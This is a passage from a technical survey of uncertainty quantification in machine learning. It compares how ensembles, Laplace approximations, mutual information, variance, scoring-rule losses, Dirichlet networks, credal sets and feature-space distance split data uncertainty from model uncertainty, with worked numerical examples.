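Rügamer shows that the posterior remains spread over all such divisions even with unlimited data. In this example, with a single input, one unit's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, although the function is known exactly. Rügamer counts this spread as epistemic uncertainty, but all these networks make the same predictions, so it isn't uncertainty about p*(y|x).

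Rügamer also tested this on data from a known network with five inputs and five hidden units, using training sets of 64 to 16,384 examples. When the fitted network also had five hidden units, its predictions approached the true function as the data increased, but the total variance of its weights stayed constant. The variance vanished when Rügamer considered only one ordering of the units. In wider networks, with up to 40 units, the division of work among units closely followed the predicted distribution. The proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer, and deeper networks have further redundancies.

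These redundancies probably also help explain why some individual weights differed greatly between Izmailov and colleagues' chains on CIFAR-10, even though the chains agreed well on about 91% of the predicted probabilities. A measure based on the spread of the weights would have greatly overstated the model uncertainty in the predictions.

Redundancy also causes trouble for the Laplace approximation. If both weights of the first unit equal a and both weights of the second equal b, the two units together compute 4x whenever a² + b² = 4, so the equivalent networks lie on an arc of a circle. The approximation's bell curve, however, extends along straight lines. Moving along the tangent from a = b = 1.41 to a = 1.91 and b = 0.91 changes the output to 4.5x. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (Miani, 2026) attributes the poor fit of networks sampled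 from a Laplace approximation to this kind of mismatch. Treating the output as linear in the weights avoids the problem because it never runs the network with the sampled weights.

### Larger networks

Training even five copies of a very large network may take too much compute, so developers have tried sharing weights between ensemble members. In *BatchEnsemble*, all the members use the same large weight matrices and differ only in small vectors that rescale them. Gillis and Trappenberg cite Zamyatin and colleagues (2026), who found that such members compute nearly identical functions, so their disagreement is of little use for estimating model uncertainty. They also cite Kirsch (2025), who found that the estimated model uncertainty of large models can collapse even when the members are nominally independent.

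Miani's alternative keeps one trained network and assigns a variance of zero to weight changes that would alter its predictions on the training data, and a variance of one to those that would not. Consider a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ whose training examples all have x₂ = 0. The data determine w₁ but do not constrain w₂. The model uncertainty is therefore zero for a new input with x₂ = 0, and 9 for one with x₂ = 3.

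These directions are hard to find in a large network, and Miani developed two algorithms for finding them. One samples the weights, and the other computes the uncertainty of a prediction directly, using little memory. Miani reports state-of-the-art calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs for large models. The method is designed for uncertainty about what the training inputs leave entirely open, but not for uncertainty caused by noise in a small sample. It would give the coin a variance of zero after three throws, because any change to q alters the prediction for those throws.

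Large language models present a further obstacle, since the Laplace approximation needs the training data to compute the Hessian and developers seldom release them. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, start from the approximation

Var(p) ≈ gᵀ Cov(θ) g

where p is the predicted probability and g holds its derivatives with respect to the weights. They then assume that all the weights have the same variance and are uncorrelated, which leaves the squared length of g, up to a constant factor. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through an unmodified model.

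The equal-variance assumption is crude, but Grünefeld and colleagues argue that estimating the covariance from substitute data can be worse. They trained a text classifier on messages from 20 newsgroups and estimated the covariance separately from messages on science, computing, recreation and politics. Each estimate understated the uncertainty on its own topic. The equal-variance assumption also gave a ranking of test messages closer to the one from the full training data, with a rank correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.920 to 0.962 for the single-topic estimates.

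Because the constant factor is unknown, the result can only rank inputs for a given model. If the coin's single weight is the logarithm of its odds, the derivative of q is q(1 − q), or 0.22 at the fitted value of 2/3. The squared derivative is 0.049 whether that value was fitted to three throws or 300.

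## Entropy and mutual information as measures of the two kinds

An ensemble or a posterior gives many predictions for each input, but most applications need one number for each kind of uncertainty. The usual method takes the entropy of the averaged prediction as the total uncertainty and splits it into a data part and a model part.

### Splitting the entropy of the average

Write p₁, …, p_N for the label distributions that the N members of an ensemble predict for an input, and p̄ for their average. Then

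H(p̄) = (1/N) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) + (1/N) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

KL(p ‖ q) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, Σₖ pₖ log₂(pₖ / qₖ). This sum appeared in the formula for cross-entropy as the extra loss from predicting q when the labels follow p.

The split follows from writing the logarithm of each ratio as log₂ pᵢₖ − log₂ p̄ₖ and averaging over the members. The first logarithm contributes minus the members' average entropy. Because the average of the pᵢ is p̄, the second contributes −Σₖ p̄ₖ log₂ p̄ₖ, which is H(p̄). The average divergence is therefore H(p̄) minus the average entropy, and rearranging gives the formula.

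The average entropy estimates data uncertainty. The average divergence, which is the *mutual information* between the label and the choice of member, estimates model uncertainty. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021) explain in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* that settling on one network removes the doubt about which network is right, so the entropy of its prediction can only be data uncertainty. Since nobody knows which network is right, the estimate averages this entropy over all of them.

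Three small ensembles for a two-class question illustrate the split. Each ensemble's average prediction is one half, so its total uncertainty is 1 bit.

| Ensemble | Members' probabilities for the first class | Data uncertainty | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| B | 0, 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| C | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.65 bits | 0.35 bits |

In C, the members' entropies are 0.47, 1 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.65. The blurred scan was like A. The four networks' outputs for the tapir, two at 0.95 and two at 0.05, are close to B and give 0.29 bits of data uncertainty and 0.71 bits of model uncertainty.

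The formula comes from active learning. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) wanted to find the input whose label would most reduce the entropy of the posterior over a model's parameters. This is hard to compute directly, because the model may have very many parameters and every possible label of every candidate input needs its own updated posterior. But the expected reduction equals the mutual information between the parameters and the label, which is symmetric, so they could compute it from the entropies of the label using only the current posterior. It is highest where individual settings of the parameters give confident but conflicting predictions, which make the average prediction uncertain, so they named the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD.

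Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, presented the same formula as a way to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. They tested it on an artificial curve whose noise varied from place to place, with most of the 750 training points in three clusters. The mutual information was high in the gaps between the clusters, while the total entropy did not pick out the gaps. On a simulated two-dimensional system, the mutual information was highest in one corner although the data were scarcest in another. They attribute this to the system's behavior being harder to learn in the first corner.

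### Mutual information as expected regret

Mutual information also equals the average *regret* if each member of the ensemble is equally likely to be right. Regret is the extra loss from predicting p̄ when the true label distribution is p, which is KL(p ‖ p̄). *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) derives this equality for Bayesian prediction in general. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues use it to argue that the common measures of model uncertainty are estimates of regret.

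Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, derive the split from the loss. Total uncertainty is the lowest expected loss a forecaster can achieve knowing only the second-order distribution. Data uncertainty is the expected loss of a forecaster who learns the true label distribution before predicting, and model uncertainty is the difference. In ensemble B, a forecaster who predicts one half expects to lose 1 bit, but would lose nothing after learning which member is right. In C, the same information would reduce the expected loss from 1 bit to 0.65.

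This interpretation assumes that the second-order distribution fairly describes what might be true. Suppose both members of ensemble A predict 0.5 but the true probability is 0.9. The regret is then 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, but the mutual information is zero. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, call such shared error the invisible part of epistemic uncertainty. They point out that the members' average entropy includes it, so it is counted in the estimate of data uncertainty.

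### Properties that a measure should have

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022), the objection is that mutual information doesn't measure ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues list the properties they would expect of good measures, given a second-order distribution Q:

- A0: No measure is ever negative.
- A1: Model uncertainty is zero if Q puts all its probability on one label distribution.
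- A2: Model and total uncertainty are at their highest if Q is uniform.
- A3: Model and total uncertainty rise if Q spreads out while its mean stays the same. (A weaker version only requires that they don't fall.)
- A4: Data and total uncertainty rise if Q moves towards equal class probabilities without changing shape. (This also has a weaker version.)
- A5: Model uncertainty stays the same if Q moves without changing shape.

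Mutual information satisfies A0 and A1 but not A2. With two classes and a uniform Q, the average prediction is one half, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The average entropy over all probabilities from 0 to 1 is 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.72 bits, which leaves 0.28 bits of model uncertainty, compared with 1 bit for Ensemble B.

A uniform Q, the prior for the coin in the previous section, is the usual way to represent complete ignorance. Under the split, most of the uncertainty therefore counts as data uncertainty before the first throw. After two heads in three throws, the model uncertainty is 0.13 bits and the data uncertainty is 0.84 bits. After 200 heads in 300 throws, they are 0.002 and 0.92 bits. By contrast, someone who believes ensemble B knows a lot, because they know the outcome is certain one way or the other. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between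 hypotheses, not ignorance.

The figure of 0.28 bits makes sense as expected regret. An ignorant forecaster predicts one half, and learning the coin's exact probability would often improve that prediction only slightly, because many of the possible coins are close to fair. In case B, the same information would reveal the outcome. The higher number for B is therefore right as a measure of how much the prediction could improve, but not as a measure of how little the forecaster knows about the coin.

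Mutual information satisfies A3, although Wimmer and colleagues also say that it doesn't, and Toure and Stephens (2026) repeat the claim in *Not Just How Much, But Where*. The supporting example moves from an even mixture of 0.45 and 0.95 to the uniform distribution. This changes the mean from 0.7 to 0.5, so it doesn't test A3, which concerns spreads that keep the mean fixed. Sale and colleagues later proved that mutual information always rises when Q spreads out around a fixed mean. The total stays the same because it depends only on the mean, while spreading the predictions lowers their average entropy because entropy is concave.

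No measure can satisfy both A2 and the strict version of A3. If we replace each probability q drawn from the uniform distribution by 1 with probability q and by 0 otherwise, the mean stays the same and we get ensemble B. Strict A3 then requires B to have higher model uncertainty than the uniform distribution, but A2 requires the uniform distribution to have the maximum. Sale and colleagues call A2 controversial, and this conflict is a good reason to give up A2.

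The violation of A5 is real but can be small. Wimmer and colleagues compare uniform distributions on the intervals from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0.45 to 0.85, and report model uncertainties of 0.04 and 0.08 bits. Exact integration gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits. The difference is larger for the interval from 0 to 0.4, at the edge of the range, which gives 0.068 bits.

Toure and Stephens explain the effect with an approximation that holds when the predictions are close together:

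mutual information ≈ ½ Σₖ Var(pₖ) / p̄ₖ

The result is in nats (1 nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, bits). Dividing by p̄ₖ gives the same variance more weight for a rare class. This suits logarithmic loss, under which predicting 0.5 when the true probability is 0.6 gives a regret of 0.03 bits, but predicting 0.01 when it is 0.11 gives a regret of 0.24 bits. Toure and Stephens regard this sensitivity as an advantage when the rare class is a dangerous disease. Measures based on variance satisfy A5 instead.

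### Whether the two parts should add up

Wimmer and colleagues object more broadly that the data term is an average over what the learner considers possible, so it changes with the learner's knowledge, although the true data uncertainty is fixed. For the coin that has not yet been tossed, the estimate is 0.72 bits, but the true figure could be anything from 0 to 1. They argue that ideal measures of total and model uncertainty would both be at their maximum before the learner has seen any data. If both use the same scale, their difference is then zero, so it could only be a lower bound on the true data uncertainty.

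They also tested the split in trained networks, using ensembles of ten and Laplace approximations. They expected the data term to approach its true value from below as the training set grew from 1% to 100% of the available images, but in three of four cases it started high and fell. These were both methods on CIFAR-10 and the ensemble on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They then shrank the images, in some cases to 3 by 3 pixels or fewer. In most cases the data term rose, as it should, but the model term stayed very low even when accuracy collapsed. The exception was the Laplace approximation on MNIST, where the model term rose and the data term stayed small.

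Some of these results are stronger evidence against the split than others. The falling data term is hard to defend, since the test images stayed the same and so did the quantity it is meant to estimate. The low model term on tiny images may be partly correct, because shrinking an image destroys information and adds real data uncertainty. The disagreement between the ensemble and the Laplace approximation shows that the method for producing the second-order distribution can matter as much as the formula applied to it.

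### Combinations that a small ensemble cannot produce

A small ensemble also has the problem, however its networks were trained, that it can give only a few values of model uncertainty when the data uncertainty is zero. With two members and two classes, each member is then certain of one class, so the model uncertainty is 0 bits if they agree and 1 bit if they disagree. With five members, the votes can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, which give 0, 0.72 and 0.97 bits.

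Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, worked out which pairs of values an ensemble of N members can never produce. To get a total between two of the values above, at least one member must be unsure. For two classes, they prove that the lowest data uncertainty for such a total occurs when exactly one member is unsure and all the others are certain. If the unsure member gives the second class a probability of s, the data uncertainty is

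H(s, 1 − s) / N

This is at most log(2)/N, or 1/N bits, so the forbidden region lies entirely below that level. For five members, this is 0.2 bits.

With more than two classes, the unsure member could divide its probability between any two of them. Christensen and colleagues conjecture that the boundary still consists of such cases. They proved that the data uncertainty along these candidate curves is at most log(2)/N for any number of classes. For ten classes, the claim that the whole forbidden region stays below that level therefore depends on the conjecture, which their simulations support.

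The restriction matters most for confident predictions. Suppose the average prediction gives the second of two classes a probability of 0.01, so the total uncertainty is 0.081 bits. The largest possible model uncertainty is then 0.010 bits with two members, 0.024 with five and 0.034 with ten, which is still only 42% of the total. If the average probability falls to 0.0001, the maximum share for ten members falls to 23%.

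Christensen and colleagues checked this on EfficientNet image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, using both ensembles and dropout. They left three of the ten classes out of training to use as unfamiliar inputs. The trained ensembles' predictions stayed within the predicted boundary, and many lay close to the corner where both uncertainties are small. When the networks grew from 4 million to 41 million weights, both uncertainties fell, and model uncertainty's share of the total shrank to about 20%. Larger networks make more confident predictions, so more of their predictions fall in the corner, where data uncertainty must exceed model uncertainty. Christensen and colleagues consider this one cause of the shrinking share, but not the only one.

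The larger networks were nevertheless better at recognising the unfamiliar classes. The data term was often more useful for detecting them than the model term, although in the usual theory the model term serves that purpose.

### Small ensembles underestimate disagreement

A small ensemble also underestimates mutual information on average. Suppose each training run is equally likely to produce a network that assigns probability 1 to the first of two classes or to the second. With unlimited runs, the mutual information would be 1 bit. Two networks agree half the time, so an ensemble of two gives 0 or 1 bit with equal probability, and 0.5 bits on average. An ensemble of five gives 0.83 bits on average.

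This happens because the members' own average, p̄, fits them better than the average of all possible networks would. The variance of a small sample is too low for the same reason, and statisticians correct it by multiplying by N/(N − 1). Ravanbakhsh and colleagues apply this factor to mutual information. Christensen and colleagues object that no such factor is exact for mutual information, and instead use the *jackknife*, which recomputes the estimate with each member left out in turn and extrapolates from the change. In this example, both corrections give exactly 1 bit for two members but 1.04 bits for five, which exceeds the 1-bit maximum for two classes.

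With the jackknife correction, the average mutual information in Christensen and colleagues' experiments stayed mostly flat as they added ensemble members. Much of the apparent growth of model uncertainty in larger ensembles therefore comes from a decrease in the bias that the jackknife corrects.

### Why larger networks disagree less

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) expected mutual information to fall with more training data and to rise with more weights, since a larger network can fit the data in more ways. They varied both, using dropout and ensembles of ten simple networks. On MNIST, more data did lower the estimate, but so did more weights. On CIFAR-10, they expected the estimate to peak for large networks trained on few images, but it was low there, which is the "hole" in the title.

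Their second expectation is weaker than it looks, because many settings of the weights can compute the same function, as Rügamer's analysis showed. Larger networks were also somewhat more accurate, so their true regret may have been lower. But this can't explain the results for unfamiliar images. Large networks trained on few CIFAR-10 photographs had lower model uncertainty on pictures of house numbers than on ordinary test photographs, which made the measure worse than random guessing at telling the two sets of images apart.

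Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes an explanation based on averaging. Suppose each member of an ensemble is itself the average of M networks. As M grows, these averages approach the same distribution and stop disagreeing. If the underlying networks are each certain but disagree with one another, as in ensemble B, each average approaches one half. The result looks like ensemble A, and the whole bit of entropy now counts as data uncertainty instead of model uncertainty, although no new information has been added. Kirsch proves that this happens for explicit ensembles of ensembles. He also split 24 image classifiers into groups of different sizes and averaged within each group. Larger groups gave lower mutual information on unfamiliar images and made these images slightly harder to detect.

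Kirsch's hypothesis is that a wide network similarly averages over many internal parts. To test it, he trained a wide network on MNIST and learned ten masks that each selected a different part of it. The ten parts disagreed almost as much as an ensemble of ten separately trained networks of the same width. This is suggestive, but the training rewarded the masks for being different. The result therefore shows that diverse parts can be found in a wide network, but not that the network was averaging over them. Kirsch also says that the experiment doesn't prove the mechanism. Ensemble members can also become alike in networks of ordinary size. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that separately trained graph neural networks, which take nodes and the links between them as input, have different weights but compute nearly the same function.

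Falling disagreement may also reflect real improvement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues averaged the predictions of pairs of similarly sized language models and measured how much this reduced the loss, a quantity that behaves much like mutual information. They separated this visible part of the models' regret from the error that remained after averaging. In one family of models, the fitted trends imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces the visible part by 31% and the remaining error by 42%. Disagreement therefore shrinks but accounts for a growing share of the regret. That share depends on an estimate of the lowest achievable loss, because nobody knows the true probabilities of the next word.

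## Measures built on variance, losses, evidence, sets and distance

Mutual information comes from the logarithmic loss and needs a second-order distribution. Other measures use a different loss, represent model uncertainty in another way, or do not use probabilities. Ensemble C from the previous section is a convenient test case. Its three members give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the entropy split gave it 0.65 bits of data uncertainty and 0.35 bits of model uncertainty.

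### Variance, class by class

In regression, total uncertainty is usually split using the *law of total variance*, which also gave the earlier formula for a missing variable w. Here, the choice of ensemble member replaces w. The average of the members' predicted noise variances estimates data uncertainty, and the variance of their predicted means estimates model uncertainty.

A class label isn't a number, so classification needs an extra step. Sale and colleagues treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question, where Yₖ is 1 if class k occurs and 0 otherwise. If pₖ is the probability that a randomly chosen member gives to class k, then

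Var(Yₖ) = E[pₖ(1 − pₖ)] + Var(pₖ)

For the first class in ensemble C, the data term is (0.09 + 0.25 + 0.09)/3 = 0.143 and the model term is (0.16 + 0 + 0.16)/3 = 0.107. They add up to 0.25, the variance of a fair coin flip. Summing each term over the classes gives its value for the whole prediction, which is double the value for one class when there are two classes.

Uncertainty figures for single classes are useful when some mistakes are more serious than others. Sale and colleagues trained an ensemble on body scans of cancer patients. For one patient with several tumours, data uncertainty and model uncertainty were both low for melanoma but high for lung cancer and lymphoma. A doctor could then label more scans of only those two diseases, which could not have been identified from a single overall number.

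Unlike mutual information, variance isn't sensitive to whether a class is rare. Two ensemble members that predict 0.45 and 0.55 have a variance of 0.0025, and so do two that predict 0.01 and 0.11, but the mutual information is 0.007 bits for the first pair and 0.037 bits for the second. Sale and colleagues prove that variance satisfies every property on Wimmer and colleagues' list, including A5, except the requirement that the uniform distribution have the highest model uncertainty. The uniform distribution scores 0.083, while ensemble B, whose members assign probability 1 to opposite classes, scores 0.25.

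Variance and mutual information often perform alike in practice. Sale and colleagues used an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 to pick out photographs of house numbers. A random house number scored higher than a random test photograph 76.1% of the time with variance and 76.0% of the time with mutual information.

### One recipe for many losses

The split of cross-entropy into entropy and regret has a counterpart for every proper scoring rule, which *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) uses to build a whole family of measures:

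L(p, q) = H(p) + D(p, q)

Here L(p, q) is the expected loss from predicting q when the labels follow p, H(p) is the lowest achievable loss, and D(p, q) is the regret. The total uncertainty of an ensemble is H(p̄), and its two parts are the averages of H(pᵢ) and D(pᵢ, p̄). For a two-class prediction under squared error, H(p) is p(1 − p) and D(p, q) is (p − q)², which gives the variance split.

The recipe also works for the zero–one loss, which is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one. H(p) is then one minus the highest class probability. Ensemble C has a total uncertainty of 0.5, with 0.23 for data uncertainty and 0.27 for model uncertainty. An ensemble whose two members give the first class probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 has zero model uncertainty, although its mutual information is 0.09 bits. Both members choose the first class, so finding out which of them is right would not change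 the choice. This measure is reasonable for someone who acts only on the top class, but not for someone who uses the probabilities to set insurance premiums.

### Divergence in the other direction

Regret depends on the true label distribution, which nobody knows. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* replaces it with estimates from the ensemble, and there is more than one way to do this. Mutual information treats each member in turn as the truth and the average as the prediction. Reversing the roles gives

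(1/N) Σᵢ KL(p̄ ‖ pᵢ)

*Reverse mutual information* is the extra loss from predicting with one randomly chosen member when the labels follow the average. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) introduced it, and for ensemble C it is 0.491 bits. The *expected pairwise divergence* is the extra loss when the labels follow one randomly chosen member and the prediction comes from a second random draw, which may pick the same member. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) proves that this equals the sum of mutual information and reverse mutual information, which for ensemble C is 0.354 + 0.491 = 0.845 bits.

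The reversed measure is much more sensitive than ordinary mutual information to a member that gives a class a probability at or near zero. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) gives a three-class example in which one member predicts (½, ½, 0) and another (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The average gives the third class a probability of one sixth, but the first member gives it zero, so the reverse mutual information is infinite. The ordinary mutual information is only 0.19 bits. In exact arithmetic a softmax output is never zero, but one overconfident network can still dominate the result. The reversed measure and the average entropy also don't add up to the total entropy. In ensemble C, they add up to 1.14 bits, but the total is 1 bit.

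### Measures as consequences of modelling choices

One way to choose among the many candidate measures is to list desirable properties and check which measure has them, as Wimmer and colleagues did. Alamri and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary, because the choice of a model and a loss determines the measures.

The ordinary risk of a model is its expected loss on labels drawn from reality. Alamri and colleagues start from a *subjective risk* that swaps the two. They draw labels from the model and calculate the loss of the true distribution p* on those labels. Averaged over an ensemble, this risk has three parts:

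D(p̄, p*) + (1/N) Σᵢ D(pᵢ, p̄) + (1/N) Σᵢ H(pᵢ)

They call the three parts *grounding*, *disagreement* and *average entropy*. With logarithmic loss, disagreement is the usual estimate of model uncertainty, and average entropy is the usual estimate of data uncertainty. With squared error, these two parts are the terms of the variance split. If the true probability for ensemble C is 0.9, grounding is 0.74 bits, disagreement is 0.35 and average entropy is 0.65. If the true probability is 0.5, grounding falls to zero and the other two stay the same, because they don't depend on it.

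On this view, the disputed properties restrict the choice of loss. Alamri and colleagues show that disagreement satisfies A5 for every ensemble only if the loss has constant curvature, as squared error does. For two classes, no loss that satisfies A5 can also impose an unlimited penalty for assigning probability to impossible outcomes. For example, if a model gives probability 0.5 to an outcome that never happens, the grounding term is 0.25 under squared error but infinite under logarithmic loss.

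They also work out how far apart the two common measures can be. If every member's probability lies between ε and 1 − ε, then, in nats,

2 Var(p) ≤ mutual information ≤ Var(p) / (2ε(1 − ε))

For ensemble C, ε is 0.1, the limits are 0.21 and 0.59 nats, and the mutual information is 0.25 nats. Large differences require predictions close to 0 or 1.

This explains well why the measures disagree, but one still has to argue about which properties a measure should have. The direction of the risk is also a choice. If one draws labels from reality and scores the members in the ordinary way, the average logarithmic loss again contains a disagreement term, but with the members' geometric mean in place of p̄. For ensemble C, this term is 0.49 bits instead of 0.35. Alamri and colleagues prefer their direction partly because it penalises confident belief in outcomes that reality doesn't support, which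 is an argument about how a measure should behave, much like an axiom.

Their experiments also give a reason to use the usual names carefully. They trained networks on a two-class problem with known probabilities and a curved boundary. With 20,000 examples, networks of one or two hidden units were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted, and wider networks removed the excess. Someone who read the entropy of the small networks' predictions as data uncertainty would have attributed this excess to the data, although the model caused it. Alamri and colleagues also avoid calling disagreement "epistemic", since its formula doesn't show whether more data would reduce it.

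### Networks that output evidence

A *Dirichlet network* needs no ensemble. For each input it outputs one positive number αₖ per class, and these define a second-order distribution over label distributions q:

p(q) ∝ Πₖ qₖ^(αₖ − 1)

The average prediction for class k is αₖ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of all the αₖ. This sum is called the *precision*, and the distribution is more concentrated when it is higher. The αₖ act like counts of evidence. For example, the coin's posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with two classes, in which each αₖ is one more than the number of times that side came up. Two heads in three throws give α = (3, 2) and a precision of 5, and 200 heads in 300 throws give a precision of 302.

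Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, point out that an ordinary classifier has this form if αₖ is the exponential of the score for class k. The softmax output is then the average prediction. Scores of 2 and 0 give a softmax output of 0.88 for the first class, and so do scores of −5 and −7, but the precisions are 8.4 and 0.008. Ordinary training depends only on the average, so it leaves the precision arbitrary.

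To give the precision a meaning, Malinin and Gales trained their *prior networks* with two targets. For ordinary training examples, the target was a sharp Dirichlet distribution around the recorded class. For unfamiliar inputs, taken from another dataset or generated artificially, the target was a flat Dirichlet distribution with every αₖ equal to 1. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes *posterior networks*, which instead predict how much evidence to add to a flat prior. Some compute this amount from how common the input's hidden representation is in the training data. *Evidential networks* work similarly but add a penalty that steers the output towards the desired uncertainty.

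The entropy split has an exact formula for a Dirichlet distribution, so one pass through the network gives both terms. Malinin and Gales interpret the mutual information as a third kind of uncertainty, *distributional uncertainty*, which arises when the test inputs differ from the training inputs. They expand the integral for the prediction to

p(y|x, D) = ∫∫ p(y|q) p(q|x, θ) p(θ|D) dq dθ

and assign the three factors to data, distributional and model uncertainty in that order. A network that has never seen a tapir should output a flat distribution for one, even if its weights are known exactly. In practice they used a single setting of the weights, which removes the last factor. Distributional uncertainty is still uncertainty about the true label distribution, so under the definition in use here it is a form of model uncertainty. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019)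 also treats it as another name for epistemic uncertainty, while *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021) keeps it apart from doubt about the model.

A second-order distribution with a density also has an entropy of its own, the *differential entropy*:

−∫ p(q) log p(q) dq

Differential entropy is highest when the distribution is uniform, so it satisfies property A2, which mutual information violates. For two classes, it is zero for the uniform distribution and falls without limit as the probability concentrates at the two certain predictions, as in ensemble B. Mutual information ranks these two cases in the opposite order. Because differential entropy can be negative, it can't be a term in a sum like the entropy split.

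Malinin and Gales found a case where the choice between differential entropy and mutual information matters. They trained a prior network on MNIST digits and used characters from other alphabets as unfamiliar inputs. On clean images, both measures separated the two almost perfectly. When they added heavy noise to both the training and test images, an unfamiliar character still scored higher than a digit 99.8% of the time on differential entropy, but only 22.3% of the time on mutual information, far worse than guessing. This is probably because a flat distribution over ten classes has a mutual information of only 0.54 bits, out of a possible 3.3, so noisy digits could easily score higher. The result favours differential entropy for a network trained to output flat distributions, but it is weaker evidence about other methods.

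In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. An evidential network and a posterior network did worse than a single ordinary network at deciding when to abstain, and were among the worst at detecting unfamiliar images. Critics also doubt that training on one label per input can teach these networks the right precision.

### Sets of plausible distributions

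A second-order distribution weighs the possible label distributions against one another. A *credal set* only separates the plausible ones from the rest. Shaker and Hüllermeier describe a split based on the highest and lowest entropy in the set Q:

max H(q) = min H(q) + (max H(q) − min H(q))

The maximum entropy over the set, or *upper entropy*, measures total uncertainty. The minimum, or *lower entropy*, measures data uncertainty, and the difference between them measures model uncertainty. If ensemble C defines the set, the plausible probabilities run from 0.1 to 0.9, and the total uncertainty of 1 bit splits into 0.47 bits of data uncertainty and 0.53 bits of model uncertainty.

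The set does not record how many networks made each prediction. If 98 networks predict 0.5, one predicts 0.9 and one predicts 0.1, the gap is still 0.53 bits, while the mutual information is 0.01 bits. Disregarding the counts is prudent if one of the outliers may be right, but it also means that one badly trained network can determine the result. For a coin of unknown bias, the set includes every probability from 0 to 1, so the gap is the full 1 bit. Representing the same ignorance by a uniform distribution gave a mutual information of only 0.28 bits.

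The gap can behave strangely. It is 0.03 bits for probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, but 0.41 bits for those between 0.1 and 0.3, although the two intervals are equally wide. An alternative that Shaker and Hüllermeier also describe is the *generalised Hartley measure*:

GH(Q) = Σ_A m(A) log₂|A|

The sum is over all groups A of classes, |A| is the number of classes in the group, and m(A) is the weight assigned to the group without being divided among its classes. In ensemble C, each class has a probability of at least 0.1, which leaves a weight of 0.8 undivided. Model uncertainty is then 0.8 bits, and subtracting this from the upper entropy gives 0.2 bits of data uncertainty. The same set therefore has two quite different splits. The Hartley measure also becomes impractical with many classes, because the number of groups doubles with each added class.

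González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, object that both splits define one part by subtraction, without independently justifying what remains. They propose measuring model uncertainty as half the largest distance between any two distributions in the set. If the distance between two distributions is the largest difference in their probabilities for any event, ensemble C scores 0.4 and the two narrow intervals each score 0.1. Data uncertainty becomes a range, from 0.1 to 0.5 for ensemble C, because the set does not determine how random the outcome is. Reporting a range answers Wimmer and colleagues' complaint that the usual data term is an average over the learner's beliefs treated as a known quantity.

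All these figures depend on how the developer builds the set. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) warns of this for the entropy gap. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compares two constructions. A *convex hull* contains all weighted averages of the members' predictions. A *box* contains every distribution whose class probabilities stay between the members' lowest and highest values. For the members (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the box includes (½, ⅓, ⅙), but the hull doesn't, because every weighted average of the members gives the first two classes equal probabilities.

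Some systems use sets alongside other measures. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) built a text classifier that gives an interval for statements such as "the review praises the service", from the lowest to the highest prediction of five small networks. They measure model uncertainty by the variance of the five predictions and use a separate output to estimate data uncertainty.

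### Distance in feature space

Distance-based measures, such as the variance in SNGP, compare an input's hidden representation f(x) with those of the training data. A simpler version gives each class a centre cₖ in that space and computes

u(x) = 1 − maxₖ exp(−‖f(x) − cₖ‖² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ is again a length scale. Hofman and colleagues list a method of this kind, *deterministic uncertainty quantification*, alongside SNGP. They also list *deep deterministic uncertainty*, which estimates how densely the training examples fill the region around f(x).

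Distance measures can detect an unfamiliar input even when all members of an ensemble agree about it and mutual information is zero. They fail when the input is familiar but has few labels. Every throw of a coin has the same input, so the distance is zero after three throws and after 300, although three throws leave far more doubt about the coin's probability of heads.

Distance contains no information about noise, so developers need another measure for data uncertainty, such as the entropy of the softmax output. The two measures have different units, so adding them would not give a meaningful total.

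| Family | What it needs | Question about model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | An ensemble or other second-order distribution | How widely do the predicted probabilities scatter? |
| Reverse divergence | An ensemble in which no member rules out an outcome that others allow | How much would using one random member cost if the average were right? |
| Loss-based | A second-order distribution and a proper scoring rule | How much would knowing the true label distribution reduce the expected loss? |
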